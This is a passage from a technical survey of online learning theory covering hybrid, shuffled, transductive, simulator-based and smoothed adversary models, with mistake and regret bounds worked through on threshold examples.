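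The conversion can waste many samples when L is much larger than d. Thresholds in double precision have L = 61, so stopping SOA at a random round needs 6,100 samples for an expected error of 1%, while the one-inclusion predictor needs 99. On the real line, L is infinite and the conversion gives no bound, but 99 samples are still enough for the one-inclusion predictor.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed this gap for every class by proving a bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which matches the known lower bounds up to a constant factor. Since d is never larger than L, Littlestone's theorem no longer gives an advantage when there are two labels. According to *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the theorem remains useful for problems with more than two labels, where the VC dimension is not defined.

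### Random inputs with adversarial labels

Suppose the inputs are still drawn independently from one distribution, but an adversary can choose any labels. *Hybrid Stochastic-Adversarial On-line Learning* (Lazaric and Munos, 2009) gives the example of a company predicting which users will buy a product. The mix of ages and salaries among its users changes little, but their preferences may shift abruptly when a competitor releases something new. In the paper's model, the adversary can base each label on the current input and everything that happened in earlier rounds.

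The learner works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it groups the rules in H that label all past inputs identically, keeps one rule from each group, and runs Hedge on the kept rules until the epoch ends. For n past inputs, there are at most (en/d)^d groups.

With 512 past inputs, thresholds fall into 513 groups, and Hedge runs on one threshold from each group. Over the next 512 rounds, its regret against those thresholds is at most 40. The best threshold may not be among them, but one from the same group is, and the two disagree only on new inputs that fall between the same two neighbouring past inputs. When 512 old and 512 new inputs are in random order along the line, the longest run of new ones is about nine, much like the longest run of heads in 1,024 coin tosses. Leaving out the other thresholds therefore adds about nine mistakes at most, whatever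 labels the adversary chooses.

For any class with finite VC dimension d, Lazaric and Munos obtain regret of order √(dT ln T), the same rate as the standard bound for ERM with random labels. They attribute the match to the definition of the VC dimension, which already accounts for every possible labelling of a set of points. Like a fixed cover, their method fails if the adversary also controls the inputs.

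Rakhlin and colleagues removed the logarithm for a learner that knows the input distribution. Their bound is twice the classical Rademacher complexity, which is the counterpart for independent inputs of the sequential Rademacher complexity. For thresholds, the classical complexity is the average highest point of a random walk with T steps, because a threshold's score is the sum of the random signs from the leftmost input up to its cut. This average is about 24.7 for T = 1,000.

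The regret is therefore at most about 50. It is at least 24.7, the learner's expected regret when every label is a fair coin toss. An adversary that chooses the labels can thus at most about double the regret that random labels cause.

The table below gives the smallest expected regret a learner can guarantee for thresholds over 1,000 rounds. In the first row, the inputs are uniform and the learner knows this.

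| Inputs | Labels that fit a threshold | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | between 3.2 and 7.0 | between 25 and 50 |
| Chosen by the adversary | 500 | 500 |

Consistent labels do not help when the adversary chooses the inputs, as the binary search example showed. The VC dimension determines the outcome in both cells of the first row, and the Littlestone dimension determines it in both cells of the second.

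Rakhlin and colleagues suspected that a learner that does not know the distribution could do equally well. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) still cites the rate √(dT ln T) for that case. The paper also studies an adversary that picks a labelling rule from a fixed class in each round before seeing the input. The paper's learner needs no list of groups, and its regret depends on the richness of the patterns of disagreement between H and the adversary's class. If both classes are thresholds, two rules disagree on an interval, and intervals have VC dimension 2. The regret is then of order √(T ln T), even if the adversary changes its threshold in every round.

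### Shuffled inputs

In the second row of the table, the adversary controls both which inputs appear and when. In *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that chooses all the inputs and labels, which are then shuffled at random. They prove that the VC dimension again determines which classes are learnable.

For thresholds, the argument about the gap carries over unchanged, since it needs only that each input in a group is equally likely to have come last. Shuffling the 1,000 labelled inputs from a game of binary search reduces the coin-tossing learner's expected number of mistakes from 500 to at most 7.0. The adversary's power therefore comes from the order of the inputs, since it presents each one while its label is still in doubt.

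However, some methods that work for independent draws fail under shuffling. Bernasconi and colleagues construct a learner that chooses between two actions over T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. It plays the first action until one of that action's losses repeats or is not a multiple of 1/T, then starts to learn. If the losses are independent draws from the T multiples of 1/T, a repeat occurs after about 1.25√T rounds on average, or about 1,250 rounds out of a million, so waiting adds little to the learner's total loss.

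A shuffled list that contains each multiple once has no repeats, so the learner plays the first action for the whole game. If the second action never incurs a loss, the learner's regret is about T/2. One remedy is to divide the game into blocks of doubling length. Before each block, the learner samples with replacement from the data it has already seen, trains on that sample and uses the result until the block ends. The training data are then independent draws, as the method requires.

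## Inputs known in advance or open to simulation

In transductive online learning, the adversary can still choose any inputs in any order, but it must show the learner the whole unlabeled list before the first round. Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour introduced this game in 1995. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) illustrates it with an airport that knows its flight schedule in advance and has to decide each day how many passport officers to call in. The flights are the inputs, and the label is whether the day turns out to be busy.

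The benefit comes from seeing the list, since an adversary that fixes its inputs in secret is no weaker against a deterministic learner.

### Thresholds on a known list

T different inputs divide the line into T + 1 stretches, and all cuts within one stretch produce the same labelling of the inputs. The learner therefore faces only T + 1 labellings, and majority voting over them makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes. That is at most 9 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 19 in a million.

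A randomised learner does better still. It can keep its expected mistakes below 5 over 1,000 rounds, because the randomised Littlestone dimension of 1,001 thresholds is just under 5. The coin-tossing learner's bound for independent draws was 7.0, but that learner did not know the inputs in advance.

The adversary can reach the deterministic bound by listing the inputs of a mistake tree level by level. For the points 1 to 7, the order is 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7.

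| Round | Input | Cuts still possible | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 7 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 7 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 4 | 1 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

Each level of the tree contains exactly one input whose label is still open. An adaptive adversary would present only 4, 6 and 7. Here the adversary must also list the other four, because it cannot know in advance which branch the game will follow. If it had listed the points from left to right, the learner could have predicted 1 until the first 0 and made at most one mistake.

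Forcing M mistakes on thresholds therefore takes 2^M − 1 inputs. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) proves that no class requires more. If the adversary can force M mistakes with some list of inputs, it can still do so after removing every input except those on which it might force one of the first M mistakes. The first forced mistake always happens on the same input, the second on one of two, depending on the first label, the third on one of four, and so on, so at most 2^M − 1 inputs remain.

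For thresholds in double precision, where L = 61, an unrestricted adversary can force 61 mistakes in 61 rounds. If it has to reveal the list in advance, it needs 2⁶¹ − 1 inputs (about 2.3 × 10¹⁸) to force as many mistakes.

### Three growth rates

The same counting works for any class H with finite VC dimension d. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label T inputs in at most N ways, where N is the sum of the binomial coefficients "T choose j" for j from 0 to d. When T is at least d, N is at most (eT/d)^d.

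The proof removes one input from the list. Every labelling that H produces on the other T − 1 inputs extends to the full list in one or two ways. The labellings that extend in two ways cannot include every combination on any d of the remaining inputs, because H could then label those d inputs and the removed one in every possible way. The maximum number of labellings for T inputs and dimension d is therefore at most the maximum for T − 1 and d plus the maximum for T − 1 and d − 1, and sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the same recurrence.

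Majority voting over the N labellings makes at most log₂ N ≤ d log₂(eT/d) mistakes. For d = 10 and 1,000 rounds, the log₂ N bound is 77 mistakes, compared with 56 expected mistakes for the one-inclusion predictor on independent draws. Voting requires a list of all the labellings. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning* (2025) studies calling an ERM routine instead, and the extra mistakes that result.

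Hanneke and colleagues prove that the optimal number of mistakes can grow with T in only three ways.

| Class | Optimal number of mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d infinite | T | rules that give 1 to any finite set of points |
| d finite, L infinite | of order log T | thresholds on the real line |
| L finite | at most L, however large T is | thresholds on a million points |

No class has an optimum that grows like √T or log log T. For the lower bound in the first row, the adversary lists T points that H can label in every possible way and declares every prediction wrong. In the second row, infinite L means H contains chains of every length, so the adversary can list the inputs of a chain of length T level by level, as it did with the points 1 to 7. This forces at least ⌊log₂ T⌋ mistakes. In the third row, the learner can ignore the list and run SOA.

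For the middle row, the theorem bounds the optimum below by the larger of ⌊log₂ T⌋ and min(d, T), and above by order d log(T/d). Both ends occur, as two classes with d = 10 show in a game of 1,000 rounds. The first class combines thresholds on one line with all possible labellings of nine separate points. The adversary can force nine mistakes on the points and nine on the line, for a total of 18. The second class consists of ten separate threshold problems. On each line, the first forced mistake takes one input, and each later one takes twice as many as the one before. With 1,000 inputs, the adversary can force six mistakes on every line and a seventh on five of them, for a total of 65.

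The three rates also hold for any finite number of labels greater than two. With infinitely many labels, L can be infinite even when the learner makes at most one mistake, for example when every label also contains the name of the rule that produced it. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) replaces L and d with new dimensions and recovers three growth rates for any set of labels.

### Known inputs with arbitrary labels

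If the labels may be arbitrary, the learner can run Hedge on the N labellings, with regret of at most √((T ln N)/2). This gives the upper bound of Hanneke and colleagues, which is of order √(dT ln(T/d)). Their lower bound, of order √(dT), holds for every class with finite, positive d. When d is infinite, regret grows in proportion to T. For thresholds over 1,000 rounds, Hedge guarantees regret of at most 59.

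A different learner removes the logarithm by extending the method that Cover used for his two constant rules. This works because the learner knows all the inputs in advance.

1. In each round, the learner imagines that all later labels are fair coin tosses. It computes how many mistakes the best rule in H would then have made by the end of the game, on average. Call this A₀ if the current label is 0 and A₁ if it is 1.
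2. It answers 1 with probability ½(1 + A₀ − A₁). A single label changes the best rule's total by at most 1, so this is always between 0 and 1.
3. Let A be the average of A₀ and A₁, which is the forecast before the label arrives. If the label is 0, the chance of a mistake is ½ + A₀ − A. If it is 1, the chance is ½ + A₁ − A.
4. In both cases, the chance of a mistake is ½ plus the change in the forecast. Over the whole game, these changes add up to the best rule's actual mistakes minus the first forecast.

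The regret is therefore T/2 minus the first forecast, whatever the labels are. No learner can guarantee less, because every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average when the labels are coin tosses. For thresholds and 1,000 different inputs, the regret is 24.7, the same as for coin-toss labels on independent inputs. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

For any class with finite d, this regret is at most of order √(dT). *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rate for a more general game, in which the learner does not know the inputs but can simulate them. The corresponding rate against unrestricted inputs is √(LT), so seeing the list in advance replaces L with d.

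### What a known list saves when L is finite

When some rule in the class fits all the labels and L is finite, an unrestricted adversary can force L mistakes. Whether knowing the list of inputs in advance reduces this number depends on the class. It does not help with the class of all labellings of L points, since the adversary can list those points and label each one opposite to the learner's prediction. It also does not help with c thresholds if the game is long enough, because the level-by-level list forces all ⌊log₂ c⌋ mistakes.

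In 1997, Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour built classes for which the list removes a third of the mistakes. They could not rule out much larger savings, since their lower bound for all classes was only of order √(log L). Hanneke and colleagues raised it to order log L. Chase and colleagues closed the gap with two results:

- For every class with finite L of at least 800, the adversary can force at least √L/10 mistakes.
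- For every L of at least 43, there is some class of that dimension on which a learner makes at most 48√L mistakes.

Knowing the list in advance can therefore reduce the optimal number of mistakes to no lower than its square root, up to a constant factor. The second result applies only to specially built classes, and the constants in the two bounds are far apart. The upper bound of 48√L is smaller than L only when L exceeds 2,304, so it gives no improvement for smaller L. For L = 10,000, the smallest optimum for any class with a known list is between 10 and 4,800 mistakes.

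For the lower bound, the adversary starts with 2^L rules, one for each path of a shattered tree of depth L. If at least an ε fraction of the remaining rules assigns each label to an input, the adversary gives the label the learner did not predict. Otherwise it gives the majority label, because forcing a mistake would leave too few rules to force later ones.

For L = 10,000, ε is 2^(−50). The adversary simulates every course of the game with at most ten forced mistakes and lists the roughly 20 million inputs it would need. If it forced only ten mistakes in the actual game, the list would contain a complete path of the tree, and the labels along that path would identify a single rule. But ten forced mistakes divide the number of rules by at most 2^500, and the 20 million other rounds, each removing less than a 2^(−50) share, make almost no difference. About 2^9,500 rules would remain, which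 is a contradiction, so the adversary must force more than ten mistakes. The 2023 proof listed the whole tree level by level, and a list that long gives a much weaker bound.

The class for the upper bound also comes from a tree, with a different input at each of its 2^L − 1 branching points. Each path has one rule, whose labels are fixed along that path and can be chosen freely elsewhere. If the labels elsewhere were all 0, the learner would learn nothing from them, and the adversary could force L mistakes by listing the tree level by level. Chase and colleagues instead set each of them to 1 at random with a small probability of about 2^(−√L). The learner can safely guess 0 at inputs off the true path, and each label it sees there rules out a few rules. By the time it reaches the inputs on the true path, it has usually learned enough to predict their labels.

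A rough calculation shows why √L is the right scale. Suppose the probability of a 1 is 2^(−k).

1. The adversary can list L/(2k) inputs from the bottom level of the tree. Any labelling of them still fits about 2^(L/2) rules, so it can force a mistake on each one.
2. It can also list the top k/2 levels. Off-path labels of 1 are so rare there that it can give the label 0 to every off-path input and force a mistake on every level.

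With L = 10,000, the first list forces 500 mistakes when k = 10 and the second forces 500 when k = 1,000, but each forces only 50 when k = 100.

The learner must still handle an adversary that places inputs from the true path early, or omits the inputs above them, so that the learner cannot tell whether an input lies on the path. The learner runs a growing set of predictors based on different assumptions about which inputs lie on the path, and weights them by past performance. Chase and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner can match the bound and whether a class on far fewer points would suffice.

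### Simulating a dependent process

People rarely know all future inputs, but they often have a model of the process that generates them, such as a weather model. In the game of Voitovych and colleagues, nature draws the whole sequence of T inputs from a distribution P*, and each input may depend on the earlier ones in any way. The learner has a simulator that returns independent sample sequences from a distribution P that approximates P*. A list known in advance is the special case in which P* always produces the same sequence. The labels come from a function f* that nature fixes before it draws the inputs.

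Suppose the simulator is exact, f* is a threshold and the game has 1,000 rounds. The learner simulates 1,000 sequences and takes the input from one random round of each. Thresholds can label these 1,000 points in 1,001 ways, and the learner keeps one threshold for each labelling. One of the kept thresholds lies in the same gap between neighbouring points as f*'s cut, so it disagrees with f* only on inputs in that gap. By the counting argument for independent draws, a fresh point sampled the same way lands in the gap with probability at most 2/1,001. The expected number of inputs in the gap over the real game is therefore less than two.

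Dependence between rounds does not matter here, because expected values add even for dependent events. Hedge on the 1,001 thresholds then makes at most about 13 mistakes in expectation. A learner that does not use the simulator and picks any rule that fits the labels so far can fail badly on such processes.

With N simulated sequences and an inexact simulator, the regret for a class of VC dimension d is at most of order

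d log T + dT/N + d·KL + KL · T / log(1 + N/T)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(P*/P) over the sequences that nature produces. If the simulator makes every real sequence 1,000 times less likely than it should, KL is about 10. An exact simulator has KL = 0, and N = T samples then give regret of order d log T, as for independent inputs.

The last term shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows. With KL = 1 and 1,000 rounds, it is about 100 for a million samples and 33 for a trillion, up to a constant factor. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this slow decrease is essentially unavoidable for learners that can only request complete sequences.

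### Labels that depend on the inputs

Nature has to fix f* in advance because otherwise it could repeat the binary-search game. Suppose the inputs follow a random path down a mistake tree for thresholds, and each label is 1 exactly when the next input lies to the right. Even to a learner that knows this distribution perfectly, each label is a fair coin toss. Arbitrary labels don't cause this problem when the list of inputs is known in advance, because the learner has already seen where the next input lies.

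Voitovych and colleagues prove that even when f* is fixed, if it may lie outside H, regret on thresholds is of order T for any finite number of simulated sequences, even from an exact simulator. For example, a line may contain a huge number of separate intervals, each with its own hidden cut, where f* labels every interval by its own cut. The process picks an interval at random and runs a binary search for the cut there. The simulated sequences almost certainly fall in other intervals, so they give the learner no information about this cut, and it errs half the time, while a threshold at the hidden cut makes no mistakes. If f* were itself a threshold, its labels could change in only one interval, and the process would almost never pick that one.

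A conditional simulator, which takes the inputs so far and returns a possible continuation, solves this problem. On the island, the continuation shows whether the search goes left or right, and so reveals the current label before the learner has to answer. For any class with finite d and any f*, the regret is then of order √(dT(1 + KL)), and the learner needs only polynomially many samples. The labels may depend on past inputs and predictions but not on future inputs. This rules out the random path down the mistake tree, where labels depend on later inputs.

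The learner predicts much as it does with a known list, attaching coin-toss labels to the remaining inputs, but it now averages over simulated continuations. Long continuations from an inexact simulator can drift from the real process, so the learner divides the game into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current block.

Sometimes the learner can build its own simulator. In a linear dynamical system, the next input is a fixed matrix times the current one, plus random noise. A learner that does not know the matrix can draw one at random from those that plausibly fit the inputs so far, and simulate with that. For inputs with m coordinates, KL grows at most like m³ log T, so the regret still grows more slowly than T. Unlike earlier methods, this method does not require the influence of past inputs to fade.

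Voitovych and colleagues build one simulator for all processes that a computer program can generate within a given time limit. It runs a program chosen at random, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. If f* is in H and the shortest program for the real process is K bits long, the regret is at most of order d log T + d · K² · 2^K. For a 20-bit program and d = 1, the second term is about 420 million, so the bound is informative only for games with more rounds than that.

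## Smooth inputs with a known base measure

In each round, a smooth adversary picks a distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The adversary may base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but the distribution must be σ-smooth. A distribution ν is σ-smooth with respect to the base measure μ if ν(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set A of inputs, so it cannot put much probability on a set whose base measure is much smaller than σ. The learner knows both μ and σ.

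Suppose μ is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01. The adversary can draw the input uniformly from any interval of width 0.01, or from a scattered set with the same total length. It cannot put more than 10% of the probability on an interval of width 0.001. With σ = 1, only μ itself satisfies the condition, so the inputs are independent draws from μ. As σ approaches 0, the adversary can come closer to choosing single points. Early work took μ to be uniform. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, state the condition for any base measure and study a learner that does not know it.

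The idea comes from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite taking exponential time in the worst case. In their version, an adversary picks an input and random noise perturbs it slightly. Adding uniform noise of width γ to a point between 0 and 1 gives a σ-smooth distribution with σ = γ, unless the point is near 0 or 1.

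### Binary search with a blurred target

*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) describes a smooth adversary as one with bounded precision. The adversary can run a binary search on thresholds until the undecided interval is narrower than σ. After that, it can't be sure that the next input will land inside that interval.

For labels that fit a threshold, this gives a short proof of a small mistake bound. Suppose μ is uniform and the learner predicts the label of the nearer end of the undecided interval. Then every mistake at least halves that interval.

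1. While the interval is wider than σ/T, the learner makes at most log₂(T/σ) mistakes, rounded up.
2. Once the width is σ/T or less, a σ-smooth distribution puts at most 1/T of its probability on the interval. Over T rounds, this adds at most one mistake in expectation.

Over a million rounds, the total is at most 28 for σ = 0.01 and at most 41 for σ = 0.000001. The argument also works against an adaptive adversary, because the 1/T limit applies in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

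### Exponentially small noise

Rakhlin and colleagues had already studied the case of arbitrary labels in 2011. Their adversary chooses points between 0 and 1, and uniform noise of width γ is then added to each point. They proved that the regret on thresholds is of order √(T(ln T + ln(1/γ))).

The proof divides the line into T³/γ equal bins, which is 10²⁰ bins for a million rounds and γ = 0.01. Wherever one blurred input lands, another falls into the same bin with probability at most 1/T³, or 10^(−18). A million inputs form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the chance that any two share a bin is at most about one in two million. If no two do, the thresholds with cuts at the edges of the bins produce every labelling of the inputs that any threshold can. Hedge on these 10²⁰ thresholds therefore has regret at most about 4,800 against all thresholds.

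Because γ appears only inside a logarithm, the noise can be extremely small. With γ = 10^(−434), the same calculation gives a regret of about 22,800 in a million rounds. Regret grows more slowly than T whenever ln(1/γ) does, which holds even if γ shrinks like e^(−√T).

Rakhlin and colleagues sketched the same argument for half-spaces, which label every point on one side of a plane 1, using small balls instead of bins. They concluded that the Littlestone dimension is "brittle", since noise too small to measure turns an unlearnable class into a learnable one. Whether such noise makes every class with finite VC dimension learnable remained open.

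### Where the regret comes from

For a general class, the natural learner runs Hedge on a cover. It knows μ, so it can pick a cover H′ in which every near-copy disagrees with its rule h on base mass at most ε. By Haussler's theorem, (41/ε)^d rules are enough. The regret then splits into two parts:

regret ≤ √(½ T ln|H′|) + E [ max over h in H of the number of rounds in which h and its near-copy disagree ]

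The square-root term is Hedge's regret against the cover, and the rest is the cover's error. Refining the cover increases the square-root term only slightly, since halving ε adds d ln 2 to the logarithm.

A rule chosen before the game and its approximation in the cover disagree on a set of base measure at most ε. A σ-smooth distribution gives that set probability at most ε/σ, so the expected number of disagreements over T rounds is at most Tε/σ, however the adversary picks its σ-smooth distributions. With ε = σ/T, this bound is 1.

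This settles the matter under one definition of regret. As Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) explain in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, regret against an oblivious adversary can be measured against the rule with the fewest expected mistakes, which does not depend on the actual draws. With d = 1, a million rounds and σ = 0.01, that regret is at most about 3,330 for any class. An adaptive adversary makes the comparison harder, because the benchmark is the rule that does best on the actual inputs. The maximum over h stays inside the expectation, and it can be far larger than the error of any single rule.

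*Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) shows that small covers under μ do not guarantee learnability. In its example, H contains every rule that gives 1 to only finitely many points between 0 and 1, and μ is uniform. Each rule disagrees with "always 0" on a set of mass zero, so that one rule is a cover for every ε, and Hedge has no regret against it. But the inputs are all different, so after the game some rule in H gives 1 to exactly the inputs that had label 1. If the labels are coin tosses, the learner makes T/2 mistakes on average and that rule makes none. This class has infinite VC dimension, so any proof has to use a finite VC dimension to control the maximum.

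### How adaptive inputs break the usual proof

If the adversary fixes its distributions in advance, the inputs are independent, though not identically distributed, and the standard method of VC theory works. This method draws a second input from each round's distribution and swaps the two at random, as in the proof of the sequential Rademacher bound. Once the 2T points are fixed, H can label them in only about (2eT/d)^d ways, so the maximum over infinitely many rules becomes a maximum over a finite list. Haghtalab used this method in 2018 to prove regret of order √(dT ln(T/σ)) against an oblivious smooth adversary.

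An adaptive adversary chooses its distribution for round 2 after seeing the input of round 1. If we swap that input for its twin, the adversary might choose differently in every later round. Each swap doubles the number of possible histories, so after T rounds the proof has to cover about 2^T points instead of 2T. The logarithm of the number of labellings then grows like dT, which gives a regret bound of order T, no better than guessing.

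Haghtalab also gave an example with thresholds in which averages do not converge to their expected values. The first input is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4. If it is at most 1/2, all later inputs are uniform between 0 and 1/2. Otherwise they are uniform between 1/2 and 1. Every distribution here is σ-smooth with σ = 1/2. In expectation, the threshold with cut 1/2 gives 1 to half of the inputs, but in any single game it gives 1 to all of them or to none, however many rounds the game lasts.

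### Brackets

The 2020 paper handles the lack of independence with brackets, pairs of functions that bound a rule from below and above, as in Montasser's abstaining learner. Haghtalab and colleagues use them to build a finite list of sets, each of base mass at most ε, such that the inputs on which a rule and its near-copy disagree all lie inside one set on the list. Whatever the adversary does, the number of inputs that land in a given set is no more likely to be large than the number of heads in T independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε/σ. Since the list is finite, adding up the small probabilities of a large count bounds the chance that any set receives many inputs.

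Thresholds are the simplest case. With a million rounds, uniform μ and σ = 0.01, we can divide the line into a million equal cells and use the thresholds at the cell centres as the cover. Any other threshold disagrees with the nearest of these only on half a cell, which has base mass 5 × 10^(−7). A smooth distribution assigns that half-cell a probability of at most 5 × 10^(−5), so it receives at most 50 inputs on average. The fullest of the two million half-cells receives about 90. Running Hedge on the million thresholds in the cover adds at most 2,628, so the total regret is at most about 2,720.

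In general, the regret is of order √(T ln B), where B is the number of brackets that the class needs at mass σ/(4√T). For half-spaces, polytopes with a fixed number of faces and thresholds of polynomials, B is not much larger than the size of an ordinary cover, and the regret has nearly the same form as for independent inputs. For other classes of finite VC dimension, B can grow arbitrarily fast as the brackets become finer. A class can also need many brackets when it has a very small cover. For example, under the uniform distribution on an interval, one rule covers all singletons at every ε, but they need about 1/ε brackets of mass ε, because each singleton has to fit under a function of small mass.

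Haghtalab and colleagues therefore left open, at the end of the paper, whether there is a class with finite VC dimension that no learner can learn against an adaptive smooth adversary.

### Hiding each input among independent draws

A year later, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) showed in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that no such class exists. Their proof relies on a coupling, which is a way of generating two random sequences together so that each has the right distribution on its own. One sequence is the adversary's inputs. The other is a much longer list of independent draws from μ, which with high probability contains all of those inputs.

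Start with one round, and suppose the adversary wants an input distributed uniformly over a set S of base mass σ.

1. Draw k independent points Z₁, …, Z_k from μ, without looking at S.
2. If some of these points lie in S, pick one of them at random and call it X.
3. If none of them does, draw X directly from S.

A point drawn from μ that lands in S is uniformly distributed over S, so X has the distribution the adversary chose. Each draw misses S with probability 1 − σ, so X is absent from the list with probability at most (1 − σ)^k.

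Even a smooth distribution that is not uniform over a set is a mixture of distributions that are. Take uniform μ and σ = 1/2, and suppose the adversary wants density 2 on [0, 1/4] and density 1 on [1/4, 3/4]. It can toss a coin and then draw uniformly from either [0, 1/2] or [0, 1/4] ∪ [1/2, 3/4]. Both sets have base mass 1/2. The coupling first draws the set and then proceeds as before.

Over T rounds, we repeat the construction with k fresh draws each time. The adversary may choose its set in round t based on all earlier inputs, labels and predictions, so its inputs can depend on one another. The fresh draws do not depend on the set or on anything that came before, so all kT of them are independent. The probability that some input is missing from its round's list is at most T(1 − σ)^k.

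With 1,000 rounds and σ = 0.1, keeping this chance below 0.01 requires 0.9^k ≤ 10^(−5), which holds from k = 110. The simpler estimate (1 − σ)^k ≤ e^(−σk) gives k = ln(T/0.01)/σ, or 116 after rounding up. So 116,000 independent draws, 116 per round, contain all 1,000 inputs of any adaptive adversary with probability at least 0.99.

For every rule, the number of rounds in which it disagrees with its near-copy is now at most the number of listed draws on which the two disagree. The maximum of the first count over all rules is therefore at most the maximum of the second. Because the listed draws are independent, the swapping argument applies again, and finite VC dimension controls the maximum. Using the longer list increases the counts only modestly. On average, a set of base mass ε could receive up to Tε/σ of the adversary's inputs and contains kTε of the listed draws, which is more by a factor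 of about ln(T/0.01), or 11.5 in the example.

The coupling cannot guarantee that averages converge. In the example with cut 1/2, the threshold still gives 1 to all inputs or to none. The coupling works here because the learner only needs a guarantee that no small set receives too many inputs, and the number of inputs in a set never falls when the list gets longer.

Haghtalab and colleagues also study a player who receives vectors of length at most 1, one at a time, and gives each a plus or minus sign to keep the running sum small. Adding a vector can shrink the sum, so its size on a longer list doesn't bound its size on a shorter one. They therefore apply the coupling to the inner product of the next vector and the current sum. If the distributions have the same variance in every direction, every coordinate of the sum stays below order ln²(nT/σ), where n is the number of coordinates. Without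 that condition, an adversary that is smooth with σ = 1/(20n²T²) can force the largest coordinate up to order √(T/n).

### The regret bound

To finish the proof, we choose k and ε. Set k = (10 ln T)/σ. The coupling then fails with probability at most T^(−9), and a failure costs at most T mistakes, so failures add a negligible amount. For kT independent draws, VC theory bounds the expected size of the fullest disagreement set by kTε plus a term of order √(kTε · d ln(1/ε)). Together with Hedge on (41/ε)^d rules, the regret is at most of order

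√(Td ln(1/ε)) + √(kTε · d ln(1/ε)) + kTε

A good choice of ε makes kTε about as large as d ln(1/ε). This happens when ε is close to (dσ/(T ln T)) · ln(T ln T/(dσ)), and both terms that contain k are then of order d ln(T/(dσ)). The result is regret of order

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))

up to factors that grow like the logarithm of a logarithm. For d = 1, a million rounds and σ = 0.01, the chosen ε is about 1.5 × 10^(−8).

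Every class with finite VC dimension is therefore learnable against an adaptive smooth adversary, for every σ > 0 and every base measure. The bound has almost the same order as Haghtalab's for oblivious adversaries, so a smooth adversary gains very little by reacting to past draws. If d is infinite, learning fails for some base measure even at σ = 1, where the inputs are independent draws from that measure. Finite VC dimension is therefore necessary and sufficient for learnability under all base measures.

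Learning can be much easier under a particular base measure. Raman and colleagues observe that if μ puts all its mass on a single point, the adversary has to present that point in every round, so every class is learnable. They also give the example of rules that output 1 on finitely many rational numbers and 0 everywhere else. This class has infinite VC dimension, but a uniform draw is rational with probability 0, so under a uniform base measure all the rules behave like "always 0".

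The learner uses μ only to build the cover. If it can sample from μ, it can do this by drawing a large sample and keeping one rule for each labelling of it, as Lazaric and Munos do with past inputs. Hedge then keeps a weight for every rule in the cover. With d = 10, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, that is up to about 10⁶⁶ weights, so a practical learner needs a different method.

### A worst-case game inside the smooth one

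The logarithm of 1/σ in the bound is unavoidable, and the proof uses the Littlestone dimension. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 1/σ cells of width σ. The uniform distribution on a single cell is σ-smooth, so the adversary can choose any cell in each round. If H contains only thresholds with cuts at the boundaries between cells, each rule gives all points in a cell the same label, and the learner gains nothing from an input's exact position within its cell. The game is then equivalent to the unrestricted game on 1/σ points.

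For σ = 0.01 there are 100 cells and 101 thresholds, which have L = 6, so the adversary can force six mistakes when the labels fit a threshold. With arbitrary labels, it can force regret of at least √(6T/8), by the lower bound for unrestricted inputs. Both bounds still hold when H includes the other thresholds, since these only add rules that the learner is compared against.

For larger VC dimensions, Haghtalab and colleagues divide the cells into d groups of 1/(dσ) cells each. A rule consists of one threshold for each group, and these thresholds can be chosen independently.

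1. The VC dimension is d, because H can label one point from each group in every possible way, but never two points from the same group.
2. The Littlestone dimension is about d log₂(1/(dσ)). The adversary takes a complete mistake tree for one group, attaches a tree for the next group below every leaf, and continues until it has used all d groups.
3. The best possible regret for unrestricted inputs is of order √(LT). In the smooth game it is therefore at least of order √(dT log(1/(dσ))).

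With d = 10 and σ = 0.001, there are ten groups of 100 cells and L = 60. Over a million rounds, the adversary can force regret of about 2,700. It can do this with the coin-tossing strategy, fixed in advance, so the lower bound also holds for oblivious adversaries.

The upper bound contains ln(T/(dσ)) where the lower bound contains ln(1/(dσ)). If σ = 1/T and d = 1, the two logarithms differ by a factor of 2. If σ stays fixed while T grows, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows like √(ln T). At σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from a known distribution and the best regret is of order √(dT), so the logarithm in the upper bound is unnecessary.

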